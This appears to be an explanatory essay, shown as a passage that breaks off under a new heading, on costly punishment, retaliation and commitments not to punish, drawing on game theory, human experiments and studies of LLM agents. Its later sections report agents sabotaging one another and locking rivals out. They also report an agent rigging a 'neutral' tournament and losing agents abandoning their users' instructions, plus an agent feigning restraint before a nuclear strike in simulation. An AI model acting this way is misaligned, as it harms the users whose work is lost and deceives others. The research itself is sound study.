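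The first ten and last ten rounds had no punishment or messages. In rounds 11 to 20, every group had two consecutive punishment stages. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. In some groups, members could use the first stage to name the amount everyone should contribute and choose one of three reasons. In others, anyone who punished in the second stage had to write a message to the target. Each treatment had twelve groups.

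| Messages in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution in rounds 1–10, out of 20 | Average contribution in rounds 11–20, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.44 | 10.03 |
| Requests for a contribution | 11.14 | 15.03 |
| Required message when punishing in the second stage | 8.22 | 15.42 |
| Both kinds | 9.19 | 14.05 |

Contributions in rounds 11 to 20 were 40% to 54% higher with messages than without. The groups that could request contributions had started higher by chance, which may explain part of their lead. The groups with only the required message had started slightly below those without messages, so their starting level cannot explain their lead. Groups with messages also earned more in rounds 16 to 20, although the difference was only marginally significant when both kinds of message were available.

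The effect on retaliation was much weaker. The amount of first-stage punishment did not differ between treatments. Second-stage punishment did not differ significantly in a simple comparison either, but it was lower in all three message treatments after controlling for differences in contributions. Andrighetto and colleagues call this only "some indication" of an effect. Second-stage punishment is also an imperfect measure of retaliation, because members could punish people who had not punished them.

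The improvement seems to have come mainly from agreement about what to contribute. In more than 70% of requests, participants argued that everyone would be better off, while in at most 10% they used the available threat of consequences. Even when they punished in the second stage, they often used the accompanying message to ask for higher contributions in the next round. When punishment and messages ended after round 20, average contributions fell below 10 in every treatment.

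Nobody in these groups promised not to punish, so the result does not show whether such a promise would have worked. In a contest, the closest equivalent to a requested contribution would be a proposal that both sides spend little on the fight. Such a proposal might do more than a promise not to retaliate, because the promise does not limit that spending. But each player would still gain by outspending the other, and a message sent after a single contest would come too late to affect it.

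## When the same players meet again

After a single contest, a loser can only accept the result or give up some of its own payoff to hurt the winner. If the two will meet again, the loser can also fight harder or refuse to cooperate next time. These responses are not punishment in the strict sense, because they often raise the payoff of the player who uses them. In a repeated game, it matters a great deal whether a commitment not to punish rules them out too.

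### What keeps the peace when the future matters

The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, another follows with probability δ. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that backward induction fails here because there is no known last round to start from.

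Suppose both players follow the "grim" strategy, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 points in every round, while a player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. In the version used in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the other could hold them down to, provided δ is close enough to 1. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it. Defecting in every round is always an equilibrium as well (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*).

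The same reasoning applies to the contest with a prize of 100. Two peaceful players get 50 each per round, a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets almost 100, and two players who fight in every round get 25 each. If an attack leads to fighting forever, peace holds without anyone spending points on punishment when δ is at least (100 − 50) / (100 − 25), or two-thirds. If the victim also punishes the first attack by taking 30 points from the attacker, the minimum δ falls to (70 − 50) / (70 − 25), or 0.44.

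Costly punishment therefore helps to keep the peace only between players who may not keep meeting for long. If δ is 0.9, both players could give it up and the threat of future fighting would still be enough to keep the peace. This is consistent with the contests of Lacomba and colleagues, where partners who couldn't destroy anything became peaceful about as often as partners who could. But if players also gave up fighting back in later rounds, an attacker could take almost 100 points every time, and the peace would not hold however patient the players were.

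### How much can go unanswered

Players can still leave some attacks unanswered without giving opponents a reason to attack. The strategy tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version that forgives a random share q of defections by cooperating in the next round. If q is too high, opponents gain by defecting.

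To find the limit, call the lone defector's payoff T, the payoff from mutual cooperation R, the payoff from mutual defection P and the victim's payoff S. Assume that the players are very patient. An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R. In the next round, the generous player defects with probability 1 − q, which costs the opponent R − S. The defection does not pay if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or

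q ≤ 1 − (T − R) / (R − S).

An opponent who always defects gets T when forgiven and P otherwise. This does not pay if qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or

q ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

No other plan does better against a player who reacts only to the last move, so q can be as high as the smaller of the two limits. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections.

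A commitment that blocks retaliation for each defection with probability p produces the same strategy if the player would otherwise retaliate every time. At least two-thirds of all defections must still meet retaliation, so p can be as high as 1/3 for this player. The limit is lower for a player who already lets some defections pass. A player who retaliates against 80% of them can accept a p of at most 1/6, and one who retaliates against only half is already too forgiving without any commitment.

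Chance must also decide which defections go unanswered, because an opponent who could predict the free ones would take advantage of them.

### Following one mistake

Players need some forgiveness because they can defect by accident or misread what the other did. Suppose two strict tit-for-tat players are cooperating when player A defects by mistake.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points for A and B |
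|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | 0 and 5 |
| 3 | Defects in reply | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | 0 and 5 |

The exchange continues until another mistake interrupts it, and each player averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. If both players forgive each defection with probability q = 1/3, B has a one-in-three chance of ending the feud in round 2. If B does not, A has the same chance in round 3, and so on. On average, the mistake leads to (1 − q) / q = 2 further defections.

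The difference grows over a long game. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, strict players end up defecting half the time and average 2.25 points per round. Players who forgive a third of defections defect about 3% of the time and average 2.97.

The one-third limit depends on the game, however. With δ = 0.9, the next round counts for less, and the limit falls to about 26%. At δ = 2/3, it reaches zero. In the contest, a player gains 50 points by attacking and loses 50 if attacked in return, so the first formula gives a limit of zero even for very patient players.

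If victims can punish an attack immediately, players can be more forgiving in later rounds. Suppose a victim who is free to punish always takes 30 points from the attacker, and nobody else punishes. The table shows what happens if a commitment removes this option with probability p. The δ column assumes that an attack leads to fighting forever, and the last column assumes that players are very patient and react only to the previous round.

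| Binding probability p | Attacker's expected loss to punishment | Lowest δ that keeps the peace | Attacks that can go unanswered in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.58 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0% |

A player who commits not to punish must therefore answer attacks more consistently in later rounds, which makes the pair more vulnerable to mistakes.

The formula also treats each pair in isolation. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) found that players need to be more forgiving when they play several repeated games at once and behavior in one affects behavior in another. A player with a longer memory can also treat a first offence differently from a second, as many people do.

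### How people forgive when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which another round followed with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the partner b, and the ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.

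In this game, both formulas for patient players without errors give a limit of 1 − c/b. With a continuation probability of δ and an error rate of E, the limit becomes

q ≤ 1 − c / (δ × b × (1 − 2E)).

Errors make forgiveness more useful, but they also reduce how much forgiveness is safe, because a deliberate defection is less certain to bring a response. At the lowest ratio, the limit is below zero, and Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio. At the other three ratios, a player who looks only at the last move could forgive at most 24%, 39% and 62% of defections.

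Participants exceeded all of these limits. At the three higher ratios, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Yet cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these treatments. Many participants seem to have used strategies such as tit-for-two-tats, which tolerates a single defection but retaliates after two in a row.

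People were slow to anger, but the evidence that they were fast to forgive is weaker. Once cooperation had broken down, players returned to it in 18% to 33% of the following rounds, compared with 6% to 28% when there were no errors. Their strategies varied widely, and a substantial number of players always defected, even where this earned little. According to FORRT, which records replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

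These results suggest that a commitment not to punish could instead cover only an opponent's first offence and lapse after a second, which would stop feuds that begin with a mistake. But an opponent who knew the rule might exploit it. Against tit-for-two-tats in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects in every other round averages 4 points, compared with 3 by always cooperating.

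### Do players who punish earn less?

In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, players could respond to a defection only by defecting themselves. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) added costly punishment as a third move. Its 104 participants played repeated games with changing partners, and each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3. Defecting gained 1 unit and took 1 from the partner, while punishing cost 1 and took 4 from the partner.

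The average payoffs in the table follow from how often participants chose each move. Cooperating adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, defecting adds nothing, and punishing destroys 5.

| Partner's gain from cooperation | Punishment possible | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
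| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The option to punish raised cooperation but did not significantly change average payoffs, because the damage from a small number of punishments canceled most or all of the gain. Players who punished more earned less. In the game with the smaller gain from cooperation, none of the five highest earners ever punished.

This correlation does not prove that punishing lowered players' earnings, because players who met many defectors would have earned little and also had more reason to punish. To check this, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did right after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. This makes bad luck with partners a less likely explanation, but players chose how to respond, so those who punished may have differed in other ways.

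Punishers' direct losses may account for much of the correlation. Each additional punishment was associated with an average payoff that was lower by 0.042 units per round in one game and 0.029 in the other. A player who punishes instead of defecting loses 1 unit rather than gaining 1. Spread over the 79 rounds that participants played on average, this 2-unit difference is about 0.025 units per round. This loss is a real effect of punishing, but we can infer little from it about whether punishment changes how partners behave later.

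Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argued that punishment in repeated group games can benefit the punisher if it makes free riders contribute. In a typical experiment, contributions from a group of three are doubled and shared equally, so a member who contributes 1 unit loses a third of a unit and gives each of the others two-thirds. If a punisher spends 1 unit to take 3 from a free rider, the free rider in Roberts's model makes up to nine additional contributions to avoid further losses of that size. Nine contributions give the punisher 6 units. Even if retaliation leaves both sides with equal losses, the punisher gains 2 units for each unit lost.

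The argument holds only if enough rounds remain and the target responds by cooperating. Dreber and colleagues found that punishment typically did not restore cooperation between two players. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a similar game (*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*). Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Also punishing them brought no further benefit and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

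Another objection is that the experiments behind the 2008 findings may have been too short for punishment to pay off. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* points out that they lasted no more than about ten rounds. The thirty-round experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis partly supports this objection. Punishment reliably raised earnings in that experiment, but only when players could not retaliate against a particular person.

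To learn about cause and effect, experimenters would have to assign strategies to players. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, did something similar by matching participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outperformed every individual they faced but earned less than the generous co-players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Neither strategy involved paying to punish, so the comparison supports generosity but does little to settle the dispute about punishment.

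A single player in Dreber and colleagues' game would probably have lost little by committing not to use costly punishment, since the player could still defect in return. If everyone had committed to this, the game would have become the version without punishment. Players would then have cooperated less but earned about the same.

### When both sides would rather skip the punishment

Costly punishment leaves both players worse off, so both have a reason to avoid it. Suppose a loser is about to spend 10 points to take 30 from the winner. If the winner instead gives the loser 15 points not to punish, the loser ends up 25 points better off than after punishing, and the winner ends up 15 points better off. An attacker who foresees this deal expects to lose 15 points instead of 30, which halves the threat even though nobody has committed to anything.

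Farrell and Maskin showed that the same problem affects the grim strategy. After a defection, it requires both players to defect forever for 1 point each, although they could get 3 each by cooperating again. If they can talk, they will probably agree to do so. But if players expect to be forgiven, they have no reason to cooperate.

Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for plans that players would not want to renegotiate. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a future that both like less than another future in the same plan. For very patient players, a pair of payoffs can meet this condition if there is a way to punish each player that does two things:

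- It holds the offender below the agreed payoff, even if the offender responds as well as possible.
- It gives the other player at least the agreed payoff.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass this test. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects. The offender gets 0 in that round, or 1 by refusing, instead of the usual 3. The victim gets 5, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. One round is enough for patient players, because the offender loses 3 points after gaining only 2 from the defection. More generally, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient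 equilibrium that passes the test if the players are patient enough.

In repeated contests, the equivalent would be for the attacker to spend nothing for two rounds after an attack, while the victim spends 25 points each round and takes the prize. The victim nets 75 points per round instead of the usual 50, and the attacker loses 100 in total after gaining 50 from the attack. This penalty compensates the victim, who would lose even more by punishing the attacker in the ordinary way.

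So calm players would tend to bargain away the punishments that a commitment rules out, which hurt the punisher too, and keep the penalties that benefit the victim. A commitment matters more when the victim is too angry to bargain. Farrell and Maskin assume that negotiators are competent and know everything relevant about the game, which may not be true of someone who has just lost to an attack.

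### Which commitments survive

Players may also learn over time whether commitments are worth making. In evolutionary models of this process, simulated players tend to copy whoever earns more rather than reason about the game. The commitments in these models are pledges to cooperate. Players can decline these pledges, and they usually give up some payoff to make one.

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), players can sign a pledge and then cooperate, defect or leave the game. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. Players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If either player leaves, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 1.

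The option to leave made players slightly more willing to sign, but few of them then cooperated. Once signing cost even a little, cooperation nearly disappeared and many players left. Signing and then breaking the pledge is profitable here because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. A player who cared only about payoffs would need a reward of at least 1 to keep the pledge.

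In the simulations, cooperation became dominant once the reward for keeping the pledge reached about 0.75. This may be partly because two players who sign and then defect both give up some payoff to sign and gain nothing from each other, so players who don't sign can displace them. As the reward increased, players who signed and then defected nearly disappeared, and the most successful players cooperated only when the pledge was in force.

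The results also depended on how compliance was defined. When Song and Han rewarded every signer who did not defect, some players signed, collected the reward and left. This reduced cooperation, although it could raise total welfare if the payoff for leaving was high. A reward for not punishing after a contest would have a similar loophole, because it would also go to winners, who have nothing to retaliate for, and to losers who never wanted to punish.

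In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024), players on a grid contributed to a common pot in groups of five, and a pledge took effect only if enough members signed. Without fines or rewards, only players who refused to sign survived when the required number was low, and only signers survived when it was high. Many of the surviving signers still broke the pledge instead of cooperating.

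Small fines could produce a cycle. Players who signed but defected avoided the cost of contributing, so they displaced those who signed and cooperated. Players who defected without signing also avoided the fine, so they displaced the signers who defected. Signers who cooperated then displaced the non-signers because they cooperated with one another, and the cycle restarted. A large enough fine stopped the cycle by eliminating the signers who defected. Cooperation was most common when the pledge required nearly everyone to sign and the fine was large.

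Most of these simulated players meet only once before they copy someone else. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* also considers repeated meetings, where the cost of an agreement matters less because players pay it only once, at the start. In one version, players who proposed an agreement and cooperated only if the partner accepted did much better than in single meetings. In another version without errors, repetition reduced cooperation.

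Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, applied the approach to two companies racing to develop AI. Each could pledge to take safety precautions, which would slow its development. Some simulated companies kept the pledge, some broke it, and others never signed. One type also punished partners who broke the pledge, though doing so slowed its own development. Pledges without sanctions were not enough, but voluntary pledges with sanctions led to good outcomes for society in every short race the model covered. Punishing all unsafe conduct, by contrast, could suppress risks worth taking.

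A commitment not to punish is harder to enforce in this way. Players who keep a safety pledge can punish those who break it, but players who have all given up punishment would need either an exception for violations, which could bring back the feuds they wanted to avoid, or an outside party to impose the fine. They would need neither if a device removed their ability to punish, because even a player who signed in bad faith could then punish only if the device failed.

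## Whether AI agents retaliate

Simulated players in evolutionary models follow fixed rules, but a large language model produces each choice from the text it receives, so we can't predict from theory alone whether it will retaliate. If it rarely does, a commitment not to punish can't reduce retaliation much. The measurements come mostly from public goods games, bargaining, repeated dilemmas and simulated conflicts, and the results are mixed.

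### Punishment in public goods games

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one condition, agents could then assign each other up to 10 punishment points. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. The table covers six model sizes, in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

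| Model size | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt in the next round | Change in final contribution when agents could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.12 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.51 |

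The punishment an agent had received barely predicted how much it would punish next. The strongest correlation, −0.13, accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Teo concludes that the agents did not retaliate.

However, this test is weak because the prompt for the punishment decision, as Teo reproduces it, lists only what each member contributed in the current round and leaves out any punishment the agent has received. Without that record, even a vengeful model would probably have produced a correlation near zero. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number. If these failures were random, they would have weakened any real correlation.

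The agents punished one another, often for no obvious reason. At three of the six model sizes, members who contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors. Teo argues that punishing high contributors was a reflex rather than revenge, because it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models did punish high contributors in the first round, but the 7 billion parameter model began by punishing low contributors. The pattern also changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo says it needs replication.

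Giving up punishment would not have reduced cooperation in these groups, because agents contributed slightly less when they could punish. In the human experiments that Teo cites, by contrast, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. A commitment not to punish would have saved the agents money, but most of the punishment it prevented would have been unprovoked, so the saving wouldn't show that retaliation had fallen.

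In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward one another as well as punish. In each of fifteen rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent could take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1.

None of the nine model versions punished more often than it rewarded, whereas people in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.00 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Among models trained to reason at length before they answer, it ranged from 0.08 for o1-preview to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, although both figures come from single runs. Punishment was not necessary for cooperation.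 Llama 3.3 70B agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did.

A low ratio of punishments to rewards can result from many rewards as well as from few punishments. Agents also received new identity labels every round, so they could not single out whoever had punished them. The study therefore shows how these early-2025 models preferred to enforce cooperation, but not how they would treat an opponent who had just hurt them.

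### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were far more hostile. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines for up to four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. The agents could not all succeed, and at the start none of them knew that the others existed.

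With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own by increasingly aggressive means. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- In an ending by force, one agent shut the others out.
- In an ending by passivity, all but one of the agents stopped taking part.
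- In a truce, all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- The remaining episodes never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

These figures describe how episodes ended, not how many hostile acts took place. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. There could therefore have been a lot of sabotage even where 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

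It is also unclear how much of the sabotage was retaliation. Disabling a rival's work can remove an obstacle to an agent's own, so an agent has a reason to do it even when unprovoked. In the four-stage game, such sabotage would be part of the contest in stage 3, and a commitment that covered only punishment after the contest would not prevent it. An experimenter could isolate retaliation by letting an agent damage a rival's work after the agent's own task had ended for good, when the damage could no longer help the agent.

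Many truces began when agents recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. These agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the program performed in each language, with the winner taking over the codebase. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust. It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' original instructions.

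Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device that the agents negotiated themselves. It seems closer to a promise, because the losers apparently kept to the result without anything forcing them to. In Kimbrough and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, human losers accepted the result only about 60% of the time when the flip was free or imposed. However, they were giving up their own money, whereas the agents gave up work that somebody else had requested. In a real deployment, two users would have lost that work without agreeing to a tournament. An experiment that measured only conflict between the agents would miss this loss and count the outcome as a success.

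### Turning down unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a small offer punishes the proposer.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept of sums between $10 and $10,000. The last column of the table shows how much the proposer loses for each dollar the responder gives up by rejecting an offer of that share.

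| Model | Lowest acceptable share, on average | Proposer's loss per dollar given up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | over $400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | $9.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | $7.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.5% | $5.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | $1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | $1.10 |

Punishing at the usual three-to-one ratio is equivalent to rejecting an offer of 25%. On average, only Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B would reject such an offer. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, as a selfish player should.

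The averages hide large differences between situations. According to the fitted model, when Llama 3.3 70B played on its own behalf against another AI, its threshold rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. In the same situation, Llama 3.2 3B's threshold fell from about 23% to roughly zero. An agent's willingness to punish another agent may therefore depend on the stakes, in opposite ways for two models from the same developer.

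These models had not received an actual offer, so the thresholds are only statements about what they would do. People reacted more strongly to a take they had seen, and language models may or may not react more strongly to an offer they have received. Also, the proposer chooses an unfair split, whereas the winner of a fair lottery contest does not choose to win.

### Defection and escalation

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested how models respond to an opponent's defection in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the match history, the probability that the match would end after that round, and an instruction to maximize its total score. In most tournaments, the models also played against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat. The table shows how often each model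 cooperated in the round after it cooperated and its opponent defected.

| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic strategies | 10% | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| Classic strategies | 25% | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| Classic strategies | 75% | 16.7% | 0% | – |
| Classic strategies, with a random player repeatedly added | 10% | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
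| Mainly language models | 10% | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, all three models cooperated about 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, so they were clearly reacting to the defection. But this reaction isn't necessarily retaliation, since defecting can also protect a player's own score. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost regardless of what its opponent had done, so its forgiveness rate of zero isn't evidence of retaliation. GPT-4o-mini's forgiveness rate in that tournament appears to be based on only six cases.

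Some of these models already forgave more defections than was safe. When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, an agent could safely forgive up to about 26% of defections. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both exceeded this limit in the tournament played mainly among language models. With a 25% chance of ending, the limit fell to about 11%, and GPT-4o-mini exceeded that too. A commitment to forgive more defections could make such agents easier to exploit while preventing little retaliation. GPT-4o-mini was also three times as forgiving in one tournament as in another with the same chance of ending, so its forgiveness rate probably depends on its opponents.

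Agents can stop cooperating without being provoked. When Anthropic had agents that could communicate play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Copies of one model may start a conflict together, with no first attacker to retaliate against.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The agents took 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as the use of weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those that reached at least the level of tactical nuclear weapons. No agent chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

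Payne concludes that nuclear actions usually provoked counter-escalation. But opponents who did not de-escalate may have stayed at the same level, and an opponent who was already escalating would appear to be retaliating. To show that nuclear actions provoked a response, we would need to know how the same agents behaved after milder actions.

GPT-5.2's results are more relevant to commitments not to retaliate. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games against the other two models. According to Payne, its opponents escalated because they expected it not to respond aggressively. If so, openly giving up retaliation might also encourage attacks. But GPT-5.2 held back during the fight, whereas an agent that commits only to not punishing afterwards can still respond aggressively during it. Four games are too few to tell which kind of restraint mattered.

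GPT-5.2 won six of eight games against the same two models when the games had a deadline. In one of them, it showed restraint for most of the game and then launched a large nuclear attack near the end, which a random accident in the simulation made even larger. A binding commitment would have offered some protection to its opponent, which had only GPT-5.2's past restraint to rely on.

### Imitation of human text

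Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many accounts of feuds and revenge. An agent might retaliate because retaliation usually follows an attack in such text, without anything like the anger that drives people to retaliate.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human text could explain why some models reject low offers, though they found little sign that models were merely repeating results from the experimental literature. In Payne's simulation, the role of a national leader may likewise have led models to draw on writing about nuclear strategy. The models wrote about escalation ladders without detailed instructions to do so, although their prompts mentioned "escalation control". Imitation of experts does not fully explain the models' aggression, however, because Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more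 aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Imitation also explains the results of the public goods games poorly. People often punish free riders, which raises contributions, but Teo's agents did not follow that pattern, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents preferred rewards to punishment. Training models to be helpful may counteract what they learn from human conflict. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that such training led some models to offer the other player more than half of the money.

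If agents retaliate by imitation, a commitment might work partly through its wording. An agent that has just written a pledge not to punish may keep it even when nothing enforces it. This is speculation, and the little evidence on wording is not encouraging. Teo described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and found no consistent effect on how much agents contributed, but did not compare how much they punished.

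### Instructions to win

Agents may also fight because their instructions give them a goal that someone else is blocking. This could explain much of the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment, and perhaps the effect of deadlines in Payne's. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

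Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 when given the same incompatible tasks, so instructions can't be the whole explanation.

An agent's exact goal affects whether it has a reason to punish after a contest. An agent told to earn as many points as possible is in the position of the selfish player, who never punishes after a single contest. But one told to finish ahead of its opponent has a reason to punish and to decline an optional commitment, so changing its instructions might reduce retaliation more than offering it a commitment would.

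### Calculation about later rounds

An agent that expects to meet the same opponent again may retaliate to discourage further attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as if it took future rounds into account. In the tournaments with classic strategies, it cooperated 85% of the time when matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but only 2% of the time when they had a 75% chance. GPT-4o-mini instead cooperated most in the shortest matches.

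The models' written explanations fit this difference. In a sample of moves from the shortest matches, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 99% of its explanations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 30%. But Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's explanation does not prove what caused its choice.

Teo's largest model responded less to the prospect of future rounds. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, but it generally did not cut its contribution when told that a round was the last. An agent like this might keep retaliating even when doing so could no longer influence future behavior.

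An agent that retaliates only to deter others would tend to decline a commitment not to punish unless it could protect itself in other ways. It should also stop retaliating in a known final round. Experimenters could use this to distinguish deterrence from imitation, provided the agent understands that the game is about to end.

### Misreading the game or the opponent

Some conflict may arise because agents misunderstand the situation. Anthropic's agents treated other agents as hostile when the others were only following instructions that conflicted with theirs. Some models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment also misdescribed the game. They called it zero-sum, although both players lose when an offer fails, or recommended tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round.

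An agent can also misread an opponent's move because it lacks information. Payne's simulation sometimes randomly replaced an agent's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that agent knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. A commitment to let a first offence pass would cover such accidents, although an opponent could then claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

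A visible commitment might help when agents attack because they expect hostility. However, a promise not to retaliate would not have explained to Anthropic's agents why their work kept disappearing. They also needed to know that the others had different instructions. Even an agent that promised not to retaliate could have damaged the others' work by continuing with its own task.

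## Commitments and promises among AI agents

A software agent acts only through the tools that somebody has connected to it, so an operator or an outside party can take away its means of punishing, whereas a person who gives up revenge can still take it later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices for agents. These could be new designs, or they could link agents to human arrangements such as escrow payments and legal contracts.

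No known experiment has offered AI agents an optional commitment not to punish after a contest, with or without a chosen probability. The closest experiments gave agents binding contracts, mediators or shared sanctions in other games, or let them make unenforced announcements.

### Removing the tool

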